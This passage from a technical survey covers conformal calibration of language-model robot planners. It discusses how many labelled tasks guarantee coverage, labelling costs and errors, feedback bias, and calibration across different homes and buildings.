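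*CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same adjustment for a robot that searches unfamiliar homes for an object. With 500 calibration episodes and δ at 0.01, it lowers the error level from 0.30 to 0.25 in simulation and from 0.45 to 0.39 for the physical robot.

### The minimum for one particular set

The most cautious threshold a calibrator can compute is the highest score, with v = 1. Coverage then falls short of 1 − ε only if all N tasks happened to come from the easiest 1 − ε of the distribution. The chance of that is (1 − ε)ᴺ. Keeping it at or below δ requires

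N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

| Target error rate ε | Marginal guarantee | For one set, δ = 0.05 | For one set, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 19 | 29 |
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |

The last row matters for reading the KnowNo results. Ren and colleagues plot success against help for values of ε from 0.25 down to 0.01. With the 400 tasks and the δ of 0.01 that they describe, the lowest error rate they can certify is 1.15%, so their results at ε = 0.01 can have the marginal guarantee but not the stronger one. The stronger guarantee would have required 59 more tasks, or a δ of 0.02, for which 390 tasks are enough.

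Near these minimums, extra tasks can make the robot more cautious. With ε at 15% and δ at 0.01, any set of 29 to 41 tasks has to use its highest score as the threshold. The highest of 41 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 29, so average coverage rises from 96.7% to 97.6% and the robot asks slightly more questions. At 42 tasks, the second-highest score can be the threshold, and average coverage drops to 95.3%. An engineer who has planned for 41 tasks should therefore label one more or stop at 29. The number has to be chosen before anyone sees the scores, because adding tasks until the threshold looks convenient would break the guarantee.

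### What a small set costs in use

An engineer with few calibration tasks can skip the adjustment and risk coverage well below the target, or make the adjustment and accept a more cautious robot. The table shows both choices for a target error rate of 15% and δ = 0.01.

| Calibration tasks | Unadjusted: one set in 100 has coverage below | Adjusted error level ε̂ | Position of adjusted threshold from the top | Average coverage after adjustment |
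|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 69% | 3.4% | 1st | 97% |
| 80 | 75% | 6.2% | 5th | 94% |
| 200 | 79% | 9.5% | 19th | 91% |
| 400 | 81% | 11.0% | 44th | 89% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 12.4% | 124th | 88% |

The user asked for 85% coverage, and the robot has to ask more questions to average 97% than to average 88%. This is because a lower error level raises the threshold, so more prediction sets contain two or more options.

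The results for CoFineLLM, the planner that Wang and colleagues trained to need less help, give an idea of the price. They tested it in a simulated grid world with keys, balls, boxes and doors, at four coverage targets:

| Coverage target | Steps that needed help | Missions planned without any help |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.0% | 92% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 70% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 50% |
| 96% | 13.3% | 38% |

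To guarantee 85% success for one particular calibration set, a calibrator with 400 tasks must aim for 89%, and one with 80 tasks for 94%. Interpolating between the table's rows suggests that the robot would plan roughly three quarters of its missions without help in the first case and 55% in the second. With 29 tasks, it would plan fewer than 40% without help. These are rough figures from one small model in one simple world. CoFineLLM also exceeded its targets by more than chance in samples of 400 can explain (it succeeded in 97% of missions when the target was 85%), so a planner closer to its target might need a different amount of extra help.

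Some planners need more help than others to reach the same success rate. *LBAP* (2024), which presents a method for improving a planner's confidence estimates, compares planners by varying the threshold across its full range and plotting success against help. The area under the curve measures how much success a planner achieves for the help it asks for. But a user still needs a calibration set to choose a threshold that carries a guarantee.

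Sometimes the model limits calibration more than the number of tasks does. Chen and colleagues had enough episodes to certify an error rate of 1%. Yet even when they allowed a 30% error rate, their threshold in simulation was 0.94, so any movement with a score of 0.06 or more stayed in the prediction set. A much stricter target would have removed hardly any movements. When several options remain, their robot tries the best-scoring one and backtracks if that leads nowhere, rather than asking a person, so a large set adds travel time.

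The benefit of extra tasks shrinks quickly. Going from 80 tasks to 200 lowers average coverage by about three percentage points, while going from 400 to 1,000 lowers it by about one and a half. In general, halving the spread of coverage takes four times as many tasks. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes, which keeps coverage between 88% and 92% for most calibration sets when the target is 90%. That is a sensible default for photographs with one label each, but labelling that many whole robot plans is a lot of work.

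For a 15% error rate, 200 to 400 tasks seem a reasonable compromise, but stricter targets need more. With 400 tasks, ε = 5% and δ = 0.01, the threshold has to be the 11th-highest score. The average error rate is then 2.7%, little more than half the 5% the user would have accepted.

### What published planners use

The planner in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) used far fewer calibration tasks than the others in the table below. It generates ten possible movements for a robot arm, and a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) judges which fit the instruction. If several different outcomes fit, the robot asks what the user meant. If none fits, it asks a person to demonstrate.

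One calibration set has 80 pairs of a starting scene and an instruction. Half of the instructions are ambiguous ("move the cup to a bin") and half are straightforward. Each pair takes a lot of work because the task has two or three phases, and the correct movement must be carried out before the next phase can be labelled. The planner is also recalibrated after the arm's movements are retrained.

| Planner | Calibration tasks | Target error rate | Coverage that 99 sets in 100 reach | Test tasks |
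|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, simulated tabletop (Ren and colleagues) | 400 | 15% | 85% | 200 per setting |
| *Introspective Planning* | 400 in each of three datasets | 15% | 85% | 200 per dataset |
| CoFineLLM (Wang and colleagues) | 400 | 5% | about 92% | 400 |
| CPNav, simulation (Chen and colleagues) | 500 | 30% | 70% | 200 per benchmark |
| CPNav, physical robot (Chen and colleagues) | 500, all simulated | 45% | 55% | 24 |
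| Policy steering (Yuan and colleagues) | 80 | 15% | about 75% | 40 |

KnowNo, *Introspective Planning* and CPNav adjust the error level with δ = 0.01, so their fourth column repeats the target. The other two planners don't adjust it, so their figures in that column come from the Beta law. KnowNo's published sample code draws 100 tasks, although the paper describes 400. With 100 tasks, the stronger guarantee at 15% requires lowering ε̂ to about 0.07, compared with 0.11 for 400 tasks.

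Yuan and colleagues report coverage of at least 85% for their method, but 40 test tasks are too few to rule out an unlucky calibration set. A planner with a true coverage of 75% would still cover at least 34 of the 40 tasks (85%) about one time in ten.

### A separate guarantee for each kind of request

All these sizes are for a single guarantee that covers every kind of request together. A user may want a guarantee for one kind, such as requests that involve the stove. The simplest way to provide it, which Angelopoulos and Bates describe, is to calibrate each group of requests separately and give it its own threshold, so each group needs enough tasks of its own.

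KnowNo's 400 kitchen tasks include about 57 for each of the seven instruction types. That is enough to certify a 15% error rate for one type at δ = 0.01, but the threshold must be the third-highest of the 57 scores, and coverage would average 95%. Certifying a 5% error rate for one type at the same δ requires at least 90 tasks of that type, or about 630 in total if the calibrator samples all seven types equally.

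In a home where only 2% of requests involve the stove, someone would have to collect about 4,500 requests to get 90 that do. Gathering stove requests on purpose takes much less work, but they should be used only for the stove threshold, because adding them to the general set would over-represent the stove there. They must still be a random sample of the stove requests people make. The robot must also be able to recognise the group before it picks a threshold, which is easy if the user mentions the stove and much harder if the group is "ambiguous instructions".

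### Errors that more tasks do not reduce

The Beta law describes sampling error, the difference between the calibration tasks drawn and the distribution they came from. A larger calibration set reduces this error, but not the difference between that distribution and the one the robot meets in use.

Suppose a threshold covers the correct step in 95% of plain requests and 50% of ambiguous ones, and 22% of a generator's requests are ambiguous. Coverage on the generator's tasks is then about 85%, but in a home where half of the requests are ambiguous, it is 72.5%. Most unadjusted calibration sets of 400 generator tasks give coverage within about 3.6 points of 85% on the generator's own tasks, and most sets of 40,000 give coverage within about 0.4 points. The larger set therefore makes coverage on the generator's tasks more predictable, but coverage in the home stays close to 72.5% with either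 set.

The adjustment for δ doesn't reliably protect against distribution shift either. With 400 tasks it adds about four points of coverage on average, which may offset a small shift. But an unlucky calibration set can cancel those four points by itself, and the difference in this example is more than 12 points.

In CPNav, Chen and colleagues calibrated the physical robot on 500 simulated episodes, with the simulator set up to match the robot's camera, and then tested it in two real flats. The robot found its target in 20 of 24 trials (83%), well above the promised 55%, so there is no sign that the simulated episodes were too easy. Still, they list as a limitation the assumption that simulated and real episodes are exchangeable. They could test this assumption with trials in more flats, but not with more simulated episodes.

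The formulas also assume independent tasks, so for a new home they overstate what 400 requests from a few homes can show.

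## Labelling the tasks and what it costs

The label of a calibration scenario is the correct next step given the user's goal, so the labeller has to know that goal. An outsider can tell which of two bowls is safe to microwave, but not which one the speaker meant. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the generators drew the goal along with the instruction, so the labeller could look it up, but in a home the user has to supply it.

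### One step, one right answer

For a one-step task, the labeller compares the planner's candidate steps with the goal and records the letter of the one that achieves it, or "not listed" if none does.

Even choosing the correct label can require judgement. In one of KnowNo's example prompts, the counter has a top drawer and a middle drawer, and the user asks the robot to put the Coke "in the drawer". The planner offers the top drawer and the "bottom drawer". If the user wanted the middle drawer, the labeller must decide whether "bottom" is close enough or the correct label is "not listed". A written rule keeps such decisions consistent across 400 scenarios, and it should match how the robot would act on the words "bottom drawer".

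Labellers should record the goal in words as well as the letter of the correct option. KnowNo's planner writes new options each time it runs, so labellers can't reuse an old letter once the prompt or the model changes. Wang and colleagues' planner chooses from a fixed list of valid actions, each pairing a skill with an object, so a label still applies after they retrain the model.

### Several right answers

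In another KnowNo scenario, the user says "Bring me something to drink", and the counter holds a RedBull, a Pepsi and a bottled tea. The labeller marks all three as acceptable, and the score is 1 minus the highest confidence among them. If the model gave the tea 0.50, the Pepsi 0.30 and the RedBull 0.15 (invented figures), the score is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50.

This works because the prediction set keeps every option whose confidence is above a cut-off. If it contains any acceptable option, it also contains the acceptable option with the highest confidence. Coverage therefore means the set contains at least one acceptable option.

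A labeller who marked only the Pepsi would raise the score to 0.70 and make the robot slightly more cautious than necessary. Labellers can easily disagree about which options to accept. For "I want a healthy snack", Ren and colleagues accepted the apple and the multigrain chips but not the rice chips.

### Plans

To label a plan, someone has to carry out each correct step before labelling the next. They can carry out a step on a real robot, in a simulator, or by editing the text that describes the room.

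When several steps are acceptable, the possible plans branch. A robot that has to pick up three blocks, for example, can do so in six orders. Ren and colleagues follow only one branch by taking the acceptable option with the highest confidence at each step and labelling the situation that follows, which leaves three decisions to label. The user should therefore pick the first acceptable option on the robot's list, because another choice could lead to a situation outside the labelled branch. This doesn't apply to single-step tasks, which any acceptable choice completes.

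The model's confidences determine which branch it takes, so a different model may take a different branch. The old labels then cover only part of the new plan, and someone has to label the rest.

### What the labelling times include

Ren and colleagues report that labelling 400 examples took about 1.5 hours in the one-step settings and 4 hours in the multi-step setting, or about 14 seconds for a single step and 36 seconds for a plan. The plans came from the food-sorting task with three foods on the table. If each food took one step, the labeller spent about 12 seconds on each decision, so plans seem to take longer mainly because they contain more decisions.

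These times almost certainly cover only the labelling decisions, because a robot arm could hardly sort three objects in 36 seconds while a person labelled each step. The times also leave out designing the scenarios and finding users, and the labeller never had to wait for a user to explain what they wanted.

Physical work can easily take longer than the labelling. If rearranging a counter takes one minute, rearranging it for 400 one-step scenarios takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. If a robot needs 30 seconds for each step of a three-step plan, running 400 plans takes 10 hours. Labelling text descriptions instead can save most of this time, but the descriptions then need to contain the same detection errors that the robot makes in use.

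### Labelling predicted outcomes

Yuan and colleagues ask labellers to judge the predicted outcomes of the robot arm's movements rather than a list of written plans. At each stage, their system predicts the outcomes of ten possible movements as short videos, and the vision-language model describes them in words. It merges descriptions with the same meaning. A person then marks every description that fits the instruction, or "none of the above".

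Their 80 pairs of a scene and an instruction require 160 decisions in the two-stage tasks and 240 in the three-stage task. At KnowNo's labelling pace, the decisions alone would take between half an hour and an hour. Yuan and colleagues measure human effort by how much people help the robot during use. In the task of putting a cup in a bin, people intervened in about 6% of time steps, compared with 10% and 16% under two earlier methods.

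For "move the cup to a bin", the labeller marks both the left and the right bin as correct. Someone who has never met the user can do this, because the label covers every reasonable reading of the instruction rather than one person's intention. These labels don't capture habits that the instruction doesn't mention, such as where a household keeps its soda.

The labels also depend on the arm's skill. For 10 of the 40 clear instructions in the cup task's calibration set, none of the predicted placing movements did what the user asked, so the correct label was "none of the above". If the arm later learns the requested movement, the instruction needs a new label.

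Yuan and colleagues want the prediction set to contain all acceptable options, so their score uses the acceptable option with the lowest confidence. In the drinks example, the score would be 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 instead of 0.50. The choice of rule also determines which labelling mistakes are dangerous:

| Labeller's mistake | KnowNo's rule (highest confidence) | Yuan and colleagues' rule (lowest confidence) |
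|---|---|---|
| Misses an acceptable option | Score stays the same or rises, so the robot may ask too much | Score stays the same or falls, so the robot may ask too little |
| Marks an unacceptable option | Score stays the same or falls, so the robot may ask too little | Score stays the same or rises, so the robot may ask too much |

Labellers for KnowNo should therefore leave out doubtful options, and labellers for Yuan and colleagues' system should include them.

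### Labels from simulators and other models

A simulator that knows the goal and the position of every object can often compute the correct step, as in CPNav's search for oracle paths. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) suggest labelling automatically when a true definition of safety exists but the robot cannot use it while running, for example because it takes too long to compute. Otherwise, a person watches videos of the robot and stops each one at the first unsafe moment. The viewer acts at most once per video, but the labels reflect how cautious that viewer is.

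Only the user can say which bowl they meant, because a second language model has no more information about that than the first. But once the user states the goal in a sentence, the second model can do the rest of the labelling by matching the goal to the options. CovNav automates more of the process by deriving its labels from GPT-5's scene descriptions.

*How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (2026) tests a more careful way to divide labelling between people and language models, on a task where a network predicts five human ratings. Language models supply extra ratings to improve the shape of the prediction sets. The final calibration uses 400 examples rated by people and no synthetic labels, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the synthetic labels. For nearly the same money, 400 synthetic labels from a cheap model gave slightly smaller sets than about 55 from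 an expensive one, but slightly lower coverage in the worst-covered group.

If a model's labels set the threshold, the calibrator has to allow for the model's mistakes. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), a paper on when an agent can trust its predictions of its actions' effects, gives a bound that also applies to planners. If the labelling model's label yields too low a score with probability at most β, calibrating at error rate ε keeps the true error rate below ε + β. To guarantee 85% success when β is 5%, the calibrator must calibrate for 90%.

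The value of β has to come from checking a sample of the labels. If the user checks 59 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes, the calibrator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all labels are wrong. This takes the user much less time than labelling 400 scenarios, but the higher target makes the robot ask more questions later.

### Labels from the robot's own questions

A robot in use collects labels whenever it asks a question. These labels take no extra work to collect, but they are a biased sample because the robot mostly asks when it is unsure.

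When KnowNo asks for help, the user either picks a step from the prediction set or halts the robot, so the robot learns the correct step only if the set contains it. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) calls this semi-bandit feedback. Every score collected this way is at or below the current threshold, so an engineer who computes a new threshold from these scores alone can never get a higher one, however often the robot has been failing. Asking "What did you want instead?" after each halt would recover the missing labels.

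It would not help with confident mistakes, because the robot doesn't ask about them. Treating silence as approval makes things worse. If the robot puts the soda in the top drawer with a confidence of 0.95 and the user quietly moves it to the middle one, the log would record a score of 0.05 when the true score might be 0.97. Feldman and colleagues also count every run that nobody stops as safe, but their viewers have agreed to watch for problems, whereas a user at home may be in another room.

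An invented month of 1,000 requests shows how misleading the log can be:

- The robot asks about 300 requests, and the correct step is missing from its options in 30 of them.
- It acts alone on the other 700 and gets 60 wrong, but users complain about only 15.

The true failure rate is 90 in 1,000, or 9%. A log that treats silence as success shows 45 failures, or 4.5%.

The robot can correct for this by asking about some requests at random, even when it is confident. If it checked a random tenth of the 700 confident decisions, it would find about 6 mistakes in 70. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 60 mistakes, which is correct on average because each decision had a known one-in-ten chance of being checked.

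*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) builds a full method on this idea for systems that receive a label only when they ask for it. The algorithm asks at random, with a fixed probability, and uses the labels to estimate how well every possible threshold would have done. For 1,000 requests, it would ask for about 100 labels. The paper proves that the algorithm's expected coverage approaches the target even if the requests change over time. It also proves that, in the worst case, using the request to decide whether to ask does no better than asking at a fixed rate.

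However, the proof guarantees little for a single household. With 11 candidate thresholds, its bound allows coverage to fall about 41 percentage points below the target over 1,000 requests, and 4 points over a million. Actual coverage can be much better than the bound, but a user who wants a guarantee can get a stronger one by using the randomly chosen requests as an ordinary calibration set, as long as the mix of requests doesn't change. If the household makes 20 requests a day and the robot chooses 10% of them at random, it would take about two weeks to collect the minimum of 29 labels for a 15% error rate, and 200 days to collect 400. The calibration set must contain every randomly chosen request, even those the robot would have asked about anyway, and no others.

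### How wrong labels move the threshold

People make mistakes when they label hundreds of scenarios. The effect of a wrong label depends on whether the model gave that step a low or high probability.

Take the ten scores from the earlier worked example, where the target error rate was 20% and the threshold was the ninth-lowest score:

0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.12, 0.18, 0.24, 0.31, 0.42, 0.62, 0.85

Suppose the labeller hits the wrong key in the easiest scenario and records a step that the model gave a confidence of 0.02. The score rises from 0.03 to 0.98. Or suppose that in the hardest scenario the labeller accepts the model's highest-confidence step, which is wrong but has a confidence of 0.80. The score falls from 0.85 to 0.20.

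| Labels | Threshold | Confidence an option needs | Average coverage if this happened in every calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.62 | 0.38 | 82% |
| One slip, to an unlikely step | 0.85 | 0.15 | 91% |
| One mistake in the model's favour | 0.42 | 0.58 | 73% |

In a set of 400 calibration tasks, one wrong label moves the threshold by at most one rank, which hardly matters. But 20 wrong labels that make the model look more accurate than it is could lower coverage by about five percentage points.

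### When coverage survives

Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, give a general formula for how labelling mistakes change coverage. The change equals the share of scenarios whose true score is below the threshold minus the share whose recorded score is below it. If mistakes mostly raise scores, the difference is positive and coverage exceeds the target.

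Coverage provably cannot fall below the target under two conditions. First, the chance of each labelling mistake can depend on the true label but on nothing else about the case. Second, the model must tend to give a label more confidence when that label is correct than when it is wrong.

Labelling mistakes can raise coverage or push it below the target. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier on one person's labels, which differed from the majority label of about 50 people on roughly 5% of the images. Coverage of the majority's labels rose from 90% to about 93%, and the prediction sets grew. In artificial data with ten classes, replacing 5% of labels at random raised coverage to around 94%, but coverage fell below the target when the mistakes relabelled rare classes as the most common one. Einbinder and colleagues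 also prove that for any kind of label noise, some scoring method gives lower coverage than clean labels would.

If the mistakes are purely random and their rate is known, a calibrator can correct for them. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives this formula, where r is the share of labels that a random option has replaced:

true coverage = (coverage of recorded labels − r × average share of options in the set) / (1 − r)

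If r is 5%, recorded coverage is 85% and the set contains an average of 1.5 of the five options, true coverage is (0.85 − 0.05 × 0.30) / 0.95, or about 88%. The calibrator could then lower the threshold until this figure falls to 85%, and the robot would ask fewer questions. The figure is an estimate, so a guarantee needs an extra margin for sampling error.

Robot labels probably don't meet the conditions for this correction. KnowNo shuffles its options, so C stands for a different step in each scenario, and the wrong letter a labeller is likely to pick depends on the scene. People are also more likely to err on ambiguous requests, where the planner is weakest. Einbinder and colleagues conclude that users can generally calibrate on noisy labels without a correction, but that seems too optimistic when labellers share the model's biases. Someone who assumes that "the drawer" means the top one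 will make the same mistake as KnowNo's language model, and a second language model may too.

Labellers should not see the model's confidences, and they should know the user's goal before they read the options. Calibrators should also recheck a random sample of labels. Rechecking only the scenarios with the highest scores, where the label and the model disagree, would fix the errors that make the robot too cautious but miss the labels that wrongly agree with the model. The corrected threshold could then be too low even if the original one was not.

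## Moving the robot to a new home

When a robot moves to a new home, its requests come from different people in different rooms, so the scores of the correct steps may follow a different distribution. Expected coverage can then fall below 1 − ε by at most the total variation distance between the score distributions in calibration and in use. Nobody knows this distance before labelling tasks in the new home. A guarantee for homes the robot has never entered requires sampling many homes and treating the number of homes, rather than the number of tasks, as the sample size.

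### How much coverage a move can cost

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same value. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use this distance to derive the limit on the change in coverage. Coverage is the probability of one event, that a score is no higher than the threshold, so it can differ between the old homes and the new one by at most the total variation distance.

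The table gives an invented example.

| Score of the correct step | Share of tasks, old homes | Share of tasks, new home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20% | 18% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 15% | 14% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 10% | 16% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 5% | 12% |

The new home has 6 percentage points more of its tasks in one of the two highest bands and 7 more in the other, so the distance measured over these five bands is 0.13. A threshold of 0.6 covers 85% of tasks in the old homes and 72% in the new one, so coverage falls by the full 13 points. With a threshold of 0.8, coverage falls by only 7 points, from 95% to 88%, but the failure rate more than doubles, from 5% to 12%. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the exact loss as the gap between the two cumulative distributions at the threshold, the calculation used here.

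If the two columns were swapped, coverage would rise by the same amounts and the robot would ask more questions than necessary. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out that without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether coverage will be too low or too high. They also prove a more general limit, which allows any kind of dependence between tasks. For independent tasks, this general limit can be up to twice as large as the simple one.

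Barber and colleagues stress that the distance that matters is between scores, which can be much smaller than the distance between the raw data. One photograph is usually enough to tell two kitchens apart, so the raw data from two homes are nearly always at a distance of 1, and a limit on coverage loss based on that distance would allow coverage to fall to zero. The scores reflect only what affects the planner, so new floor tiles that never appear in the text description don't change them. Scores can still change a lot in a kitchen with the same furniture if the family keeps its soda in a different drawer.

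### Why the distance stays unknown

Computing scores requires labels from the new user, and even with labels, the distance is hard to estimate. If an engineer labelled 50 tasks from the old homes in the table and sorted them into the five bands, chance alone would put them at an average distance of about 0.10 from the distribution they came from. An engineer with 50 labels from the new home can learn more by counting how often the prediction set contained the correct step.

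Correia and Louizos offer a partial way to do without labels. The planner computes a score for every option, so even without a label, the correct option's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. In the earlier example of the two bowls and the microwave, that range is 0.52 to 0.98. They use such ranges to derive a limit on the coverage lost, averaged over all possible targets. They acknowledge that this limit can be loose when nothing is known about the shift, and a range as wide as the one in the example would be of little use for judging coverage at a target of 85%.

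An engineer could also add a safety margin. If the distance were at most 0.10, calibrating for 95% would guarantee 85% on average in the new home. But without labels, the engineer can only guess the distance, so the 85% guarantee is also a guess.

### What 400 tasks from ten homes are worth

Four hundred tasks from four homes are a large sample of tasks in those homes but a sample of only four from the population of homes. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every task in a home had the same score. The calibration set would then contain four different scores, and the 341st of the 400, which is the usual threshold for a 15% error rate, would be the highest of them. A fifth home's score would exceed this threshold one time in five, so average coverage would be 80% instead of 85%. In any one new home, the robot's prediction sets would either always include the correct step or never include it.

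Real homes are less uniform. Survey statisticians measure how alike the tasks within a home are with a within-home correlation, ρ. It is 0 if knowing the home says nothing about whether the threshold covers a task, and 1 if all tasks in a home turn out the same way. With m tasks from each home and N in total, the set is worth about as much as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. The divisor is known as the design effect. For ten homes with 40 tasks each and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so the 400 tasks are worth about 82. Four homes with 100 tasks each are worth about 37.

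Even a correlation of 0.1 implies large differences between homes. If coverage averages 85%, its standard deviation from home to home is about 11 percentage points, so a home with 74% coverage would not be unusual. An engineer can check the assumed value of 0.1 by applying one threshold to all ten calibration homes and measuring the coverage in each. If the homes were equally difficult, chance would give the ten coverage rates a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be about 12.5. Ten homes give only a rough estimate of this spread.

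Adding more tasks from the same homes soon helps very little. At this correlation, tasks from ten homes can never be worth more than 100 independent tasks, however many requests each family makes. Ten tasks from each of twenty homes are worth about 105 independent tasks, which is more than the original set, and require half as many labels.

Because the effective sample size is smaller, coverage varies more from one calibration set to the next. With 400 tasks from ten homes, the standard deviation of average coverage over all homes is about 4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 400 independent tasks. Lowering the error level to 11%, the usual adjustment for 400 independent tasks, is therefore too small a correction. Lowering it to about 6%, the adjustment for 80 independent tasks, would be closer, but the design effect is an approximation and can't support a strict guarantee.

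### Counting homes

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, showed how to get a strict guarantee from grouped data. They treat predictions for a group already in the data separately from predictions for a new group. If the robot will stay in one of the homes that supplied calibration tasks, the engineer can calibrate on that home's tasks alone. If it will move to a new home, the new tasks are not exchangeable with the old ones, because tasks from the same home resemble each other more than they resemble tasks from other homes. The homes can still be exchangeable, and so can the tasks within each home.

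A simple remedy is to pick one task at random from each home and discard the rest. The remaining scores are exchangeable with the score of a random task from the new home, so the ordinary rank rule applies. The minimum sizes for a 15% error rate then apply to homes instead of tasks, so the marginal guarantee needs at least 6 homes and the dataset-conditional one with δ = 0.01 needs at least 29. This wastes most of the labels. With ten homes, the threshold would depend on ten of the 400 labels, and another random pick could give a very different threshold.

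Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep all the tasks. Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, works as follows for K calibration homes:

1. Give each home a total weight of 1/(K + 1) and divide it equally among the home's tasks.
2. Put the remaining 1/(K + 1) on an infinite score, which stands for the new home.
3. Add up the weights from the lowest score upwards. The threshold is the score at which the sum reaches 1 − ε.

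With ten homes of 40 tasks, each task has a weight of 1/440. Reaching 85% takes 374 tasks, so the threshold is the 374th-lowest score instead of the 341st. The table shows how the threshold changes with the number of homes that supply the 400 labels. Its last column assumes a correlation of 0.1, which does not affect the hierarchical threshold.

| Homes | Tasks per home | Hierarchical threshold for ε = 15% | Worth in independent tasks |
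|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | infinite, so the robot always asks | 37 |
| 10 | 40 | 374th-lowest score | 82 |
| 20 | 20 | 357th | 138 |
| 40 | 10 | 349th | 211 |
| 100 | 4 | 344th | 308 |
| 400 | 1 | 341st | 400 |

Four homes are too few for any useful guarantee at this error rate. An engineer who pools the tasks from all four and applies the ordinary conformal rule gets a finite threshold, but a weaker guarantee. Lee and colleagues' results imply that pooling the same number of tasks from each of K homes gives average coverage of at least (1 − ε) × K/(K + 1), where ε is the target error rate. For a target coverage of 85%, that is 77% with ten homes and 68% with four.

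In a simulation with numerical predictions, a coverage target of 80% and ten calibration groups of two observations each, pooling covered 76.6% of new cases, one random draw per group covered 81.8%, and the hierarchical method covered 85.5%. With 50 groups of five, all three were within 1.5 percentage points of the target. The hierarchical method is therefore cautious when there are few groups, and the choice of method matters much less when there are many.

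These methods still require the new home to be exchangeable with the old ones. Ten homes of robotics students are a poor sample for a robot that will assist older people, and the weights don't correct this. Unequal numbers of tasks are less of a problem, since a home with 300 requests counts no more than a home with 10.

### A guarantee for the average home

Hierarchical conformal prediction guarantees coverage for one random task in one random new home. Suppose a threshold covers 90% of tasks in nine homes out of ten and 40% in the tenth. The average is 85%, which meets the target. But the robot in the tenth home misses the correct step in six tasks out of ten, and this will not even out over time because the family stays in the same home.

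*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a guarantee closer to what a family wants. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the homes, the threshold covers at least a fraction 1 − ε of the new home's tasks. The calibrator first computes an ordinary threshold within each home, which is the home's 35th-lowest score if there are 40 tasks and ε is 15%. The calibrator then ranks the K homes' thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one at rank ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉.

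With ten homes and δ at 10%, the cut-off is the highest of the ten thresholds, so the most difficult home determines it for every home. Lowering δ to 5% requires at least 19 homes, and 1% requires 99. If each calibration home supplied 40 tasks, the guarantee also applies to a sample of 40 tasks from the new home. Duchi and colleagues found that such methods can produce unnecessarily large prediction sets, which would make a household robot ask more questions than it needs to.

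Even this guarantee allows a share δ of homes to fall short, and calibrating on other homes cannot change that. Duchi and colleagues show that a guarantee for each particular environment is impossible without further assumptions. Data from the old homes cannot rule out that the new one is unlike all of them, so a threshold safe in every conceivable home would have to keep every option.

A few labelled tasks from the new home help, although fewer than one might expect. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) combines them with tasks from the old homes. Because the new home has supplied only its first few tasks, it doesn't match the old homes in size. The method therefore picks an old home at random, removes it from the calibration set and treats the new home as if it would eventually have as many tasks as the removed one. It uses half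 of the new home's labelled tasks to adapt the scores to that home and the rest in the calibration.

Adding ten labelled tasks from the new home to ten old homes of 40 tasks each lowers the weight on the infinite score only from 9.1% to 8.6%, so most of the benefit must come from the adapted scores. For example, a planner could read the first five tasks from a home in its prompt, as long as it did the same for every calibration home. The method also assumes that the number of tasks from a home is unrelated to the tasks themselves, which fails if families use the robot less when it works badly. The guarantee is still an average over homes, so a family that wants a guarantee for its own home needs a new calibration set from that home.

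### Following routes in unfamiliar buildings

Robot navigation provides a direct test of what happens when a planner is calibrated in one building and used in another. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) studies software agents that follow written directions, such as "enter the second door", through scanned buildings. At each viewpoint, the agent moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops. The study covers four trained navigation models, called policies, on a collection of routes named R2R. It also covers two of these policies on REVERIE, where the instruction refers to a distant object.

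ENCP divides each step's score by 2 minus the policy's highest confidence at that step. If the policy gives its top action 0.60 and the correct one 0.30, the step's score becomes (1 − 0.30)/(2 − 0.60) = 0.50. The division admits more actions where the policy's highest confidence is low. ENCP then gives each route the score of its worst step, as KnowNo does for plans, and the guarantee likewise covers all the steps of a route together.

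Feliren and colleagues first split a common pool of routes at random 300 times, which made the routes exchangeable. Average whole-route coverage stayed within 0.0017 of the target in all six combinations of policy and collection, at targets of 70%, 80% and 90%. When they instead calibrated on routes in buildings that the policies had seen in training and tested on routes in other buildings, whole-route coverage fell below the target in every combination except the HAMT policy on REVERIE.

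ENCP probably had little to do with the exception. Feliren and colleagues also tried a simpler calibration, which treats every step as a separate data point and has no guarantee for whole routes. They write that its step coverage fell short in every case, but in their published figures it met all its targets for HAMT on REVERIE and none elsewhere. The most likely explanation is that the unfamiliar buildings were no harder than the familiar ones for this policy.

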